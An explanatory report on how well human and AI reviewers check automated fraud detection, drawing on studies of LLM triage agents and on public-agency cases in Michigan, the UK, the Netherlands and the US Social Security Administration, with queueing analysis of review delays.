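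Sharma cites an industry estimate that false alerts take up about 27% of financial-crime teams' working hours. The number of false alerts depends heavily on the detection method. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) tested several methods on synthetic money-laundering alerts. Simple rules caught 78% of the suspicious cases but produced about 4.6 false alerts for each one. A model that analysed the network of transactions caught 71%, with about 1.2 false alerts for each one.

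OCBC avoids overloading its analysts by showing them few cases. Its model scores 20,000 to 30,000 a week, and three analysts review about 100 of them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that roughly one mule in five scores too low to reach the queue. A lower cutoff would catch more of them only if the analysts stayed as careful with a longer queue, and the bank's figures don't show whether they would. Unlike mules that a tired reviewer misses, those below the cutoff never appear in anyone's record of decisions.

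### Two checks with the same mistakes

Even an attentive reviewer who distrusts the software may repeat its errors. Suppose a shop has 1,000 honest customers and its software wrongly refuses 100 of them. A reviewer who judged all 1,000 would also wrongly refuse 100. In practice she sees only the software's refusals, and the shop turns a customer away only if both refuse. She would correct about 90 of the software's wrongful refusals if her errors were independent of the software's, but none if she would refuse the same 100 customers.

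Write a and b for the two error rates and ρ for the correlation between the errors, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that both make exactly the same mistakes. The share of honest customers whom both refuse is

$$P(\text{both wrong})=ab+\rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

Here a and b are both 0.1.

| Correlation between the errors | Customers the reviewer rescues | Customers still refused |
|---|---|---|
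| 0 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 55 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 82 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 |

The reviewer correctly judges 90% of all honest customers in every row. But when the correlation between her errors and the software's is 0.5, she correctly judges only 45% of the honest customers the software has refused, who are the only honest customers she sees. Testing her on ordinary customers would not reveal this lower accuracy.

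Reviewers are more likely to repeat a model's errors when they rely on the same misleading facts. If a customer moved last week and the records don't show it, an order to the new address looks suspicious to the analyst for the same reason the model flagged it. Michigan's unemployment agency used software that averaged claimants' wages over several weeks, and a caseworker who read only the averages would have seen the same apparent fraud that the software flagged. Seeing the software's answer first makes reviewers even more likely to repeat its errors. Beck and colleagues warn against treating agreement between reviewers as proof of quality, because the same wrong suggestion may have influenced them all.

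### What makes a second check independent

Reviewers correct a model's errors most reliably when they have evidence the model lacked. The hotline staff could correct a score built on false zeros because they had the real records. Similarly, an analyst who finds the customer's new address in a delivery history can correct the model's error on the order. Agreement between the analyst and the model is also more informative if they used different evidence.

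Analysts who contact the customer can get evidence that no database holds. The customer might explain that the order is a gift, or might not recognise it at all. Contact works less well for some frauds, because a thief who controls the account may answer the phone, and a victim whom a fraudster has coached may insist that the payment is genuine. But the analyst's mistakes will then mostly come from being deceived, which is a different cause from the model's.

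The third remedy is to have the reviewer judge the case before seeing the score. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, studies found that people relied more on an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming a view. When people formed a view first and then checked it against the AI's, they relied on the AI more appropriately and could make more accurate decisions.

It is hard to say how much reviewers benefit from judging a case before they see the AI's advice. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people decided first and could then revise their decision, because researchers need the first answer to measure how the advice changed it. Those experiments therefore can't compare people who judged first with people who didn't. But the review lists second opinions, and techniques that force people to think before accepting advice, among the measures that improved reliance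 on AI. Showing the AI's uncertainty and giving the usual kinds of explanation had no clear effect.

Having analysts judge a case before they see the model's score removes only the score's influence. If an analyst relies on the same misleading address that the model used, she may still reach the same wrong conclusion, and her agreement with the score will then look like confirmation.

### When an AI agent reviews first

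Software companies increasingly offer AI agents that gather the evidence on an alert, summarise the case and often recommend a verdict. The agent does much of the analyst's work, and a person approves the result. In principle, an agent could be a more independent check than a tired analyst, since it can search many records for every case. The tests published in 2026 suggest that its independence depends heavily on how its developers build it.

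Sharma's agent shows how such a check can fail. It did worse than a simple cutoff on the fraud model's score. The agent looked up the same four kinds of evidence in the same order in all 60 cases and disagreed with the fraud model in eight. Each time, the model leaned towards fraud, but the agent judged the payment legitimate because it resembled a past legitimate payment more closely than a past fraud. Six of the eight payments were fraudulent.

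In one case, about 411,567 units of currency went to an account that had received money from nine different senders. The agent called the model's score of 0.677 the strongest evidence and said that nine senders could be suspicious. It then cleared the payment because of the resemblance. The agent gave coherent reasons in all eight cases, so coherence did not indicate better judgement.

Eight disagreements are too few to measure how bad the agent's judgement was. If it had decided each one by coin toss, it would have got six or more wrong about one time in seven. Half of the 60 payments were fraudulent by design, whereas fraud made up only about 0.2% of the payments with uncertain scores in the dataset. When fraud is that rare, an agent that leans towards clearing payments would usually be right but would still let fraud through. The agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, and a newer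 one might use the evidence better.

The agent could also have escalated a case to a person, but it never did. Sharma later tried a rule that escalated a case whenever the agent contradicted a fairly decisive score. The rule flagged two cases, both agent errors, but he had devised it after looking at the same 60 cases.

Torres and colleagues got better results. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision with the share of suspicious cases caught and has a maximum of 1. A language model given only the alert and its transactions scored 0.41, below a conventional model (0.51) and the network model (0.56). It scored 0.59 when it could also retrieve customer records, policies and similar past cases, and 0.62 with a further test of whether its verdict changed sensibly when key facts changed.

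These additions also made the agent's reasons more reliable. Without retrieval, 38% of its citations referred to evidence that did not exist. In the full system, where software rejected such citations, the figure was 2%, but about 12% of its sentences were still not properly backed by the evidence they cited. The tests used synthetic alerts and no human investigators, so the results don't show whether the better reasons would help someone spot a wrong verdict.

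An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from finding nothing. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes agents that investigated 1,247 cybersecurity alerts, 225 of which were real attacks. With each of five existing designs, between 97 and 208 of the attack investigations included at least one search that returned no results. Agents that had retrieved no records at all often dismissed the attack. With a new design, only ten of the attack investigations included an empty search. A fraud agent could make the same mistake by searching for complaints under an outdated account number and reporting that there were none.

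### What is left for the person who approves

A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary has less information about the case than the agent had. She can notice a contradiction or an implausible amount, but she can't see a record the agent missed or omitted. Her review is therefore close to the bottom row of the table, where the second check makes nearly all the same mistakes as the first.

An experiment in medicine gives a rough idea of how many errors such a reader catches. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and about the same share of planted omissions.

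If an approver did equally well on 100 fraud summaries, ten of them with the wrong verdict, she would catch about three of the errors. If she also wrongly reversed just three of the 90 correct verdicts, she would end up with about ten errors, the same number as if she had approved all 100 unread.

A second AI may not help much with omissions. The same paper tested five ways to make language models better at noticing what was missing from clinical notes, and none made them reliable enough to use. Two AI reviewers may also notice much the same things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) studied reviews of scientific papers and found that the overlap in specific criticisms was 20.9% between two AI reviewers, 5.1% between an AI and a human, and 3.4% between two humans. These figures include correct criticisms, so they don't directly measure shared mistakes, but they suggest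 that a person can add something a second AI would not, at least when that person reads the original paper.

Checking a fraud case means opening the records behind the agent's summary, including the searches that found nothing. The approver can also compare the agent's verdict with the fraud model's score and look more closely when they disagree. She could decide the case from the records before reading the verdict, but then the agent would save her little time.

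Phoning the customer is probably a better use of the minutes that the agent saves her.

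## What happened when public agencies removed or kept human checks

Michigan's unemployment agency has published how many of its fraud findings it later withdrew, with separate counts for those made by software alone and those an investigator also handled. The large difference between the two groups at first appears to be strong evidence for human review.

### Michigan's two groups of findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to decide who qualified for unemployment benefits and which recipients had committed fraud. Innocent people faced accusations and fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). In August 2015 the agency stopped letting the software issue fraud findings, and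 it later reviewed the earlier ones. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for the 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed.

| How the agency made the finding | Findings | Share later reversed | Number reversed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

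The error rate was about half as high among cases that went to an investigator, but the investigators may not have caused the difference. The agency didn't assign cases to the two groups at random, and its figures don't show why some went to an investigator. If the software passed on its stronger cases, that group would have had fewer errors even if the investigators had done nothing.

The figures also leave out anyone the investigators cleared, because both groups contain only cases that ended in a fraud penalty. The 44% could therefore come from a review that corrected most of the software's errors or from one that corrected none. If the software was wrong about 85 of every 100 people it sent to investigators, the same rate as in the first group, and the investigators confirmed all 15 real frauds, they must have wrongly confirmed about 12 people for 44% of the confirmed findings to be wrong.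 They would have cleared the other 73, or 86% of the wrongly accused. If the software was wrong about only 44 of every 100 people it sent them, the investigators would have produced the same 44% by clearing nobody.

It does establish that about 9,900 findings the agency could not later defend had already been through an investigator's hands.

The agency says that in most of the reversals, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. They may still have had to repay those benefits, though not the penalty. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

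Many accounts of MiDAS quote an error rate of 93%. Michigan Public's *State review* reported that number from an earlier review, which covered only some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged. The Associated Press (2017) noted that the number concerned findings made by the computer. The agency later said it had reviewed more than 20,000 such cases in 2016. If those are among the 40,195 computer-only cases in the final count, the agency must have reversed roughly three-quarters of the rest to reach a reversal rate of 85% for the group. The 85% figure is the better one for the software alone. With cases that also involved people included, the reversal rate was about 70%.

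The agency separately counted another 4,955 fraud cases from the same period that had been resolved through appeals, so the roughly 44,000 findings it eventually withdrew were ones the accused had never appealed.

### Why the investigators confirmed wrong findings

In May 2017, halfway through its review of the cases with staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published its reasons for reversing some of them. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers 14,454 cases, of which the agency had reversed 6,872, or 47.5%.

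| Reason for the reversal | Share of reversals | What could have prevented the error |
|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% | A different rule, or weekly pay records |
| Staff contacted the claimant and learned something new | 15% | Contacting the claimant before deciding |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5% | Waiting longer, or reopening the case |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% | Checking the file more carefully |
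| An appeals body sent the case back | 0.5% | Depends on the case |

Averaging wages over a quarter can make an honest claimant look fraudulent. Suppose a woman earns $780 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks and truthfully reports no wages. Her employer reports $3,900 for the quarter. Averaging spreads that amount over all 13 weeks, at $300 a week, so she appears to have hidden $2,400 in wages while claiming benefits.

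An investigator who checks this sum will find it correct. The error is in the averaging, which was the agency's own practice and which its staff also used. The US Department of Labor later disallowed it. Michigan's investigators could be attentive, well trained and free to disagree with the software, and still confirm the finding because the case counted as fraud under the agency's rules. The correlated errors described earlier usually come from shared data, but here the reviewer and the software also followed the same rule.

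Without the reversals caused by averaging, the agency would still have reversed about 13% of these findings, instead of 47.5%, assuming that none of the cases reversed because of averaging had a second fault. The remaining errors were mostly of a different kind, which a person could fix by contacting somebody, waiting for a reply or rereading the file.

The 72% needs some caution. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and employers often didn't cooperate. Some of the claimants may really have worked while claiming, and the agency could no longer prove it. The two announcements also divide the cases differently. In May the agency counted roughly 28,000 with "some level of staff involvement", and in August it counted 22,589 that had gone to an investigator. "Some level" could mean very little. (The August summary, which covers both groups,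 puts lack of intent ahead of wage averaging as a reason for reversals, so averaging may have mattered less in the findings that software made alone.)

A reviewer who checks cases one at a time is unlikely to discover a faulty rule, because each case looks right when judged by that rule. A small audit would have been much more likely to reveal the fault. If averaging had produced a false accusation only half the time, and the agency had asked 20 accused claimants for their weekly payslips, the chance of finding no false accusations would have been about one in a million. But someone would have had to be willing to test the rule, and investigators with caseloads normally have neither the time nor the responsibility to do that.

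According to the agency's statement to Michigan Public, trained staff made every fraud decision after August 2015 and contacted the claimant or employer if they needed more information. That change could have helped with the 15% of reversals that came from new information, but it would have done much less for the 72% while the agency kept averaging.

Contacting people also works better when they know what they are accused of. In April 2016, the state's auditor found that the agency still needed to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud, FOX 17 reported. The woman in the example could clear herself with five payslips, but only if the letter mentioned her wages.

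### The payroll check in the UK

Reviewers in the Child Benefit scheme run by HMRC, the UK tax authority, started with a second record that could contradict the first. Many of Michigan's investigators seem to have lacked one. Child Benefit claimants don't normally have to reconfirm their eligibility until the child turns 16, so payments can continue for years after a family moves abroad.

In a pilot from March to December 2024, HMRC gave the Home Office, the interior ministry, a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office checked them against airline data and told HMRC which ones seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Both departments knew that these matches couldn't prove where anyone lived. The airline data included the unused bookings mentioned earlier, and the pilot had no information about ferry or train journeys.

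Before contacting anyone, experienced compliance staff therefore looked each person up in the payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE). A claimant who was still working for a UK employer had probably not emigrated. The check required some judgement because staff had to allow for gaps in pay, workplace pensions, employers with offices abroad and company directors, whose payroll entries are weaker evidence of where they live. It removed 12% of the matches, and those people kept their payments without hearing about the enquiry.

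For everyone else, HMRC suspended the benefit at once and asked for proof of residence. If a claimant didn't reply, it ended the payments.

In August 2025 HMRC began the full rollout without the early payroll check. It had planned to use experienced staff from tax credits, another benefit, but they weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff. HMRC judged the check too complicated for them to do at the start and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension. Dunton (2025) reported in *HMRC dubbed 'cavalier' over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* that the head of HMRC gave MPs a simpler explanation in November 2025, saying the check had been left out "to streamline the process".

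The National Audit Office compared the rollout's outcomes with the pilot's, using figures from April 2026.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Eligible claimants who had payments suspended | 1,411 | 14,156 |

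(The pilot's 12% becomes 13% here because the table leaves out 79 matches that HMRC removed for other reasons, such as a claimant having died.)

In the rollout, 59% of the people who lost their payments were eligible, including those the payroll check later cleared. These figures replace several earlier ones. In January 2026 HMRC told MPs that payments had resumed for 17,048 people, or 71% (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*). That is almost 2,900 more than the number later counted as eligible, so a resumed payment presumably wasn't always a final decision.

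By contrast, the pilot's results looked worse in later figures. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* put the number of eligible people in the pilot at 933 of 3,656, so nearly three-quarters of the enquiries seemed to have found a real problem. The National Audit Office later counted 1,411 eligible people, which reduces that share to 61%. HMRC treated people who did not reply as ineligible, so it probably counted some eligible people as successes until they challenged the decision. An agency that judges a pilot before these challenges come in will tend to overrate it.

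### How much the missing check explains

Press coverage and the Treasury Committee focused on the missing payroll check, and HMRC could have avoided many of the suspensions by keeping it. HMRC brought back a simplified version in late October, after training the temporary staff to do it. By mid-November it had restored 5,327 payments as a result, none of which needed to be suspended.

If HMRC had run the same simplified check at the start, it would have spared only 38% of the eligible claimants whose payments were suspended. It would still have opened 18,467 enquiries and stopped payments to 8,829 eligible claimants. HMRC would have found an ineligible claimant in about 49% of those enquiries, compared with 61% in the pilot.

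Part of the remaining gap may come from an unplanned change. The pilot looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout went back five years, so the data flagged absences from before the child was born. HMRC noticed the change only after the rollout had begun. HMRC thinks the gap arose because it later let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, which may have let some ineligible people through. The simplified payroll check was also less strict than the original and tended to favour the claimant, so the true number of wrongful suspensions could be somewhat lower than 14,156.

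Checking payroll records also protects some claimants better than others. The records don't cover the self-employed or parents who stay at home with a baby, so even a careful check could not contradict the travel data for these groups.

The other cause of the harm was that HMRC stopped payments before asking any questions. It had done the same in the pilot, where 39% of the people it suspended were eligible. This attracted little attention because only 1,411 people were affected. HMRC took the pilot's results as support for suspending payments immediately, because its other Child Benefit enquiries found fraud or error only half the time.

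### People still made the decisions

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not automated decisions to open an enquiry, suspend a payment or end a claim. Staff suspended payments manually, following guidance and allowing for circumstances such as a request for more time. In the week beginning 20 October 2025, they opened 5,240 enquiries.

The rollout had a person in the process at the moment of suspension, but 14,156 eligible people still lost their payments. HMRC had taken away the record most likely to change that person's mind. The legal tests described earlier determine whether such a suspension would count as solely automated, but the answer hardly matters for accuracy. Someone who sees only that a family flew out and apparently never came back cannot know that the mother has been at work in Leeds every week since.

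The data itself was incomplete for Northern Ireland. Residents who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin crossed a land border where nobody recorded their return. About 800 people in the first rollout lived in Northern Ireland. Dunton reported that an HMRC official told MPs the pilot had probably included only about 140 Northern Irish cases, too few to reveal the pattern. The payroll check may also have hidden the problem during the pilot by removing employed travellers before anyone asked how they had got home.

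At a workshop in May 2025, operations, analysis and policy staff agreed to drop the check without senior approval, and they told auditors they had felt empowered to do so. An internal audit in December found that the scheme had no single senior owner and that nobody had formally assessed the risk. Staff at the same workshop also approved a new 14-page letter, with more than 70 questions, for people who had travelled to most European countries, but HMRC never tested it on claimants.

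HMRC used the travel data to find overpayments on 9,010 ineligible claims, a substantial number for a problem it previously had little means of detecting. It estimates that the first rollout will save £60 million before costs. It also handled more than 22,500 calls. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, which suggests either that few people suffered a provable loss or that few of them claimed for it.

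### What HMRC changed in March 2026

When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it put the payroll check back at the beginning and stopped suspending payments at the start of an enquiry. Claimants now have at least a month to reply, and HMRC suspends payments only if they don't. They then have another month before HMRC decides whether to end the claim.

The second change probably protects more people than the first, because eligible people can answer before losing any money. It also covers those whom the payroll records miss, such as the self-employed and parents without jobs. But people who have emigrated get at least one more month of benefit. Four weeks' benefit for a parent with one child is about £108.

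HMRC also improved the matching. The Home Office now includes ferry and Channel Tunnel records, and HMRC excludes Northern Irish residents who left through Ireland, children born after the absence and people it already knows are covered by an international agreement. HMRC now asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four, no longer asks for letters from a school or doctor, and lets claimants send their evidence online.

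At first HMRC opened 50 enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff had handled each one. HMRC raised the number to 100 a week in the second half of April. At that pace, it would take more than four and a half years to open as many enquiries as it did between August and October 2025. HMRC plans to expand gradually as experienced compliance officers join. The National Audit Office gives no outcomes for the new process, so it is too early to say how many eligible people still lose their payments.

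### Dutch caseworkers who weren't told why

Unlike HMRC's staff, who knew what they suspected, caseworkers who checked childcare benefit applications in the Netherlands often had no idea why a family's application had reached them.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay sums that could run to thousands of euros. One part of the scandal was a model that the benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, used from April 2013 to November 2019. Each month it scored new and changed applications for rent and childcare benefit from 0 to 1, and as many of the riskiest as staff could handle went to caseworkers. The finance ministry told parliament in its *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) that the caseworkers knew neither the score nor the reason for the selection. The data protection regulator, the Autoriteit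 Persoonsgegevens, had already reached a similar conclusion in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, which quotes the tax administration saying the same about its own staff.

Hiding the risk score can help reviewers judge for themselves, but hiding the reason an application was flagged is harder to defend. If the childcare model had flagged an application because of a long distance between home and nursery, a caseworker who knew this could have asked the parent about it. Without a reason, staff checked the application against the legal requirements in general and asked for documents, sometimes a full set covering a longer period. They also couldn't object if the reason was a bad one. Until October 2018, the model used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as a factor, which the regulator found discriminatory.

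A broad search was dangerous for parents because the agency applied the law very strictly. Until October 2019, a family could lose its whole benefit over a missing document or a small unpaid part of the parent's own contribution, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Kamerbrief inzake Voorstel van het lid Alkaya (SP)* (2021). As in Michigan, a caseworker could do serious harm even while following the rules carefully.

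The model selected almost 93,000 applications, and staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of them, according to Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). That figure, which would look like excellent precision to a fraud team, partly reflects how strict the rules were, because almost any gap in the paperwork counted against the applicant. The agency also trained the model on the caseworkers' decisions as examples of correct and incorrect applications, so a harsh decision could make the model more likely to select similar families.

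The model doesn't explain the whole scandal, because a separate team investigated parents through their childcare providers without relying on the model. Dienst Toeslagen also compared 1,200 of the model's selections with 1,200 other high-risk cases and found no sign that caseworkers had treated the model's selections more harshly. However, the comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable, and the agency did not assess whether the decisions were right.

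The files show that caseworkers phoned the applicant, or someone such as the nursery or landlord, in only 140 of the 1,200 cases the model had selected. In the selected childcare cases, 221 parents didn't answer the agency's letter fully or at all, and the agency sent a reminder to 71 of them.

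## What review costs in waiting time

A caseworker who phones applicants and chases missing documents will usually make better decisions, but each call makes people further back in the queue wait longer. How long they wait depends partly on how long each case takes, but more on how busy the reviewers are.

### How a queue forms

Suppose one analyst needs three minutes per alert on average, and 16 alerts arrive in an average hour. That is 48 minutes of work, so she has time for all of them. If the alerts arrived at even intervals and each took exactly three minutes, none would wait. But alerts arrive irregularly. If four come at once, the last waits nine minutes, and a quiet spell afterwards doesn't make up for the delay, because she can't use it to review alerts that haven't arrived yet.

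The share of her time that the alerts take up is her utilisation, here 80%. With λ for the number of alerts arriving per hour, μ for the number she can decide per hour, and ρ = λ/μ for her utilisation, the standard formula for the mean wait before she opens a case is

$$W=\frac{\rho}{\mu-\lambda}$$

When a new alert arrives, an average of ρ/(1−ρ) cases are ahead of it, including the one being reviewed, where ρ is the reviewer's utilisation. Each case takes three minutes, so the average wait is 12 minutes at 80% utilisation (4 cases) and 57 minutes at 95% (19 cases), although only three more alerts arrive per hour at the higher level.

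A slightly worse detector is enough to cause this. The detector in the earlier example flags 1% of legitimate payments, and about 93% of its alerts are false. Suppose the analyst's 16 alerts an hour come from that detector. It then starts to flag a few more legitimate payments, perhaps because people shop differently during the holidays, while the amount of fraud stays the same.

| Legitimate payments flagged | Alerts per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait |
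|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 16.0 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 1.1% | 17.5 | 87% | 21 minutes |
| 1.2% | 19.0 | 95% | 55 minutes |
| 1.25% | 19.7 | 99% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 1.3% | 20.4 | 102% | No limit |

In the last row, alerts arrive faster than she can decide them, so the formula no longer applies and the queue grows for as long as the overload lasts.

The formula applies to a single reviewer who never takes a break and handles cases in order of arrival. Alerts must arrive independently at a steady average rate, no customer may give up waiting, and handling times must follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few very long ones. The formula gives a long-run average, which a queue close to capacity may take days to reach.

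Most of these assumptions do not hold in real queues. If every case took exactly three minutes, the waits would be half as long. Fraud often comes in waves, which makes waits longer, and an alert raised on Friday evening may wait until Monday even in a quiet week. Larger teams have shorter waits at the same utilisation. If five analysts shared one queue, the average wait would still rise steeply, from less than two minutes at 80% utilisation to between ten and eleven minutes at 95%.

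### Who pays for the wait

The firm pays for handling time, which averages three minutes a case in every row of the table. During the waiting time, the customer goes without the parcel, the money or the account.

The wage cost per case and the customer's wait can move in opposite directions. Including idle time, the firm pays the analyst for 3 minutes 45 seconds per case at 80% utilisation and about 3 minutes 10 seconds at 95%. Keeping her busier therefore saves about 35 seconds of wages per case but makes the average customer wait 45 minutes longer. A manager who tracks only the cost per review would count that as an improvement.

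Each alert sent to review also delays the alerts behind it. At 95% utilisation, an extra alert waits 57 minutes itself and raises the total waiting time across all alerts by about 20 hours. At 80%, it raises the total by 1 hour 12 minutes. (The total wait that builds up per hour is λW, and its derivative with respect to λ is ρ(2−ρ)/[μ(1−ρ)²].) The cost of delay in the routing rule therefore depends on how busy the reviewers are, so a doubtful order that is worth reviewing on a quiet day may not be when they are nearly at capacity.

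The harm from a frozen account tends to rise in jumps, because a customer may manage for a week and then miss the rent. The people who wait longest therefore probably suffer far more than their share of the harm, and the average wait doesn't show how long they wait. In the single-analyst queue at 95% utilisation, about one alert in eight waits more than two hours, and one in 21 waits more than three.

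### The US check on telephone claims

On 14 April 2025 the US Social Security Administration, which pays state pensions and disability benefits, began an anti-fraud check on claims filed by phone. It expected to flag about 70,000 of 4.5 million phone claims a year, according to The Signal's *Social Security set to improve phone claim processing* (2025). Staff had to hold claims for up to three business days while the software ran, and anyone whose claim it flagged had to prove their identity at an office. Most of this waiting was for the software, since a person had nothing to examine unless it flagged a claim.

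Less than four weeks later, the agency's head of operations recommended ending the hold. In his memo, which the Social Security Administration (2025) released after a freedom of information request, he wrote that the hold had produced "no appreciable results in terms of actual fraud". None of the flagged cases had a high probability of fraud. Another internal document, reported in Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025), counted two probable frauds among more than 110,000 claims, with less than 1% of claims flagged. If all 110,000 claims had waited the full three days, that would be 165,000 business days of waiting for each probable fraud.

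The memo also reported that the hold had reduced field offices' ability to process telephone retirement claims on time by 25%. Press reports called this a 25% slowdown, but the average claim did not necessarily take 25% longer.

More surprisingly, the offices were processing fewer retirement claims overall. A three-day delay alone wouldn't cause that, because every claim would still come out, three days later. The hold must also have used up staff time, presumably because technicians had to put each claim aside and come back to it. That lowered the formula's service rate just as new claims were arriving at a record rate. If an office that was 80% busy lost a quarter of its capacity, its workload would be 107% of its remaining capacity, and its backlog would grow every week.

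The hold can't account for the agency's whole backlog, though. Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025) reported over 140,000 unprocessed retirement claims more than 60 days old. The check had existed for only about a month, so people had filed those claims before it began.

The agency dropped the hold in mid-May. The memo proposed flagging only the most suspicious claims and sending claims to a specialist unit if the software raised an alarm after staff had decided them. The original check may have deterred some fraudsters from phoning, and they would not appear in any count of detected fraud.

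There was a better case for checking phone requests to change the bank account that receives a benefit. Between 29 March and 26 April, the agency's tools flagged over 20,000 Social Security numbers for which such a request had failed a security measure. The agency estimated that its checks on these changes had saved $19.9 million. It also reported that up to 72% of the people flagged had not tried again, which it took as a strong sign that many of the requests were fraudulent. But as Nextgov/FCW pointed out, some may have been real people who gave up. The figures don't separate thieves from, for example, pensioners without internet access who live two hours from the nearest office. HMRC's pilot had a similar problem with the parents who didn't reply. Phoning a random sample of the people who didn't try again, on the numbers already on file, would help to show which requests were genuine.

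### Michigan freezes half a million claims

Michigan's unemployment agency, which had made false fraud findings from 2013 to 2015, went from checking claims too little to checking them too much within about three months. In spring 2020, new claims rose from about 5,000 a week to a peak of more than 388,000. The agency turned off many of its fraud filters in April because they seemed to flag too many legitimate claims, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA releases report on potential fraud exposure* (2020). A programming error also let the agency pay some claims before the software had screened them. The agency had no investigations division from 28 March to 22 May because it had moved all the investigators to other work.

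Removing the delay was expensive. The agency paid $2.7 billion to $2.8 billion between March and October 2020 on claims that probably came from impostors, according to a later outside estimate quoted in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023). That is roughly a tenth of all benefits the agency had paid by late November.

Bridge Michigan's *Michigan may have lost millions over 100,000 fake unemployment claims* reports that the agency froze at least 540,000 claims in late May, after the US Secret Service warned about stolen identities. About 340,000 of these claims had already been approved, and the other 200,000 had not yet received a payment.

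Normally about a dozen people at the agency worked on fraud. By 19 June it had more than 850 checking identities, and they had cleared 150,000 claims in the previous week, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Michigan UIA clears majority of accounts flagged for further identity verification* (2020). At the same rate per person, the usual dozen would have needed nearly five years to get through all 540,000. (Data analysis helped to clear some of the claims, so a dozen people might have managed somewhat better than that.)

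By then the agency had cleared more than 200,000 of the 340,000 active claims. By its own count, at least 59% of the people whose payments it had stopped were legitimate claimants, and it still had the rest to check. It had validated the first 140,000 within about a week of announcing the freeze, according to the State of Michigan's *Task Force Takes Action to Protect Against Unemployment Fraud, Ensure Proper Benefits* (2020). That speed suggests the agency could have spared many of these people the wait by checking their claims quickly before it stopped their payments.

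Kyle Meyette, a claimant whose payments had been on hold since mid-May, told his story in Bridge Michigan's *June 12*. He phoned the agency 225 times on 1 June alone. In the second week of June, he finally reached someone who looked at his file. She found that the agency already had his documents and released his account within three minutes. He had waited more than three weeks for a review that took the same handling time as in the queue example.

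Tonya Bosman, a restaurant server in Detroit, received a letter in late May asking for more information by a date in June. She sent the information immediately, then learned that the agency had frozen her account when it sent the letter. Her rent and health insurance were due. Under HMRC's revised process, she would have kept her payments while she replied.

It would be wrong to conclude that Michigan should have left the claims alone, given how much money impostors were taking. The agency later put likely impostor fraud at 0.46% of the benefits paid in the year from October 2020. But it had also turned the filters back on, fixed the programming error and brought back a ten-day wait for new claims, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the freeze. (The agency also stated that 99.54% of the impostor fraud happened in the first 90 days of the pandemic. The two percentages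 add up to exactly 100, so one may be a garbled version of the other.)

Slow payment did not reliably prevent fraud in pandemic unemployment programs either. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that more than 6 million Americans waited at least a month for benefits, and that four states paid nearly 14% of their benefits to likely fraudsters over six months.

### What the 80% figure means

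Two and a half years after the freeze, the agency still had about 800,000 fraud investigations open, according to a December 2023 state audit quoted in Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Unemployment agency undercalculated penalties for fraud*. The auditors found that, as of 8 December 2022, the agency had made no payments related to nearly 80% of these cases.

The 80% figure means only that no money had gone out in roughly 640,000 of the cases, while it had in the other 160,000. The unpaid cases could include both impostors whom the agency had stopped in time and genuine claimants who had never received anything, and the figure doesn't show how many there were of each. An open file on an impostor's claim does little harm unless it gets in the way of the real person whose name the impostor used. For a genuine claimant, it could mean more than two years without the money.

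(The audit's totals are also hard to reconcile. The agency had recorded 2.1 million investigations since January 2020 and closed 72.7% of them, which would leave about 573,000 open. The 800,000 presumably counts cases on some other basis.)

The age of open cases is therefore a better measure of the harm a backlog does than their number, especially when combined with whether the agency is withholding money. In its reply to the audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency gave the age for one group of cases, those in which a claimant's name matched a record of newly hired workers. Nearly half of those opened during the audit period were still open at the end of 2022, after 316 days on average.

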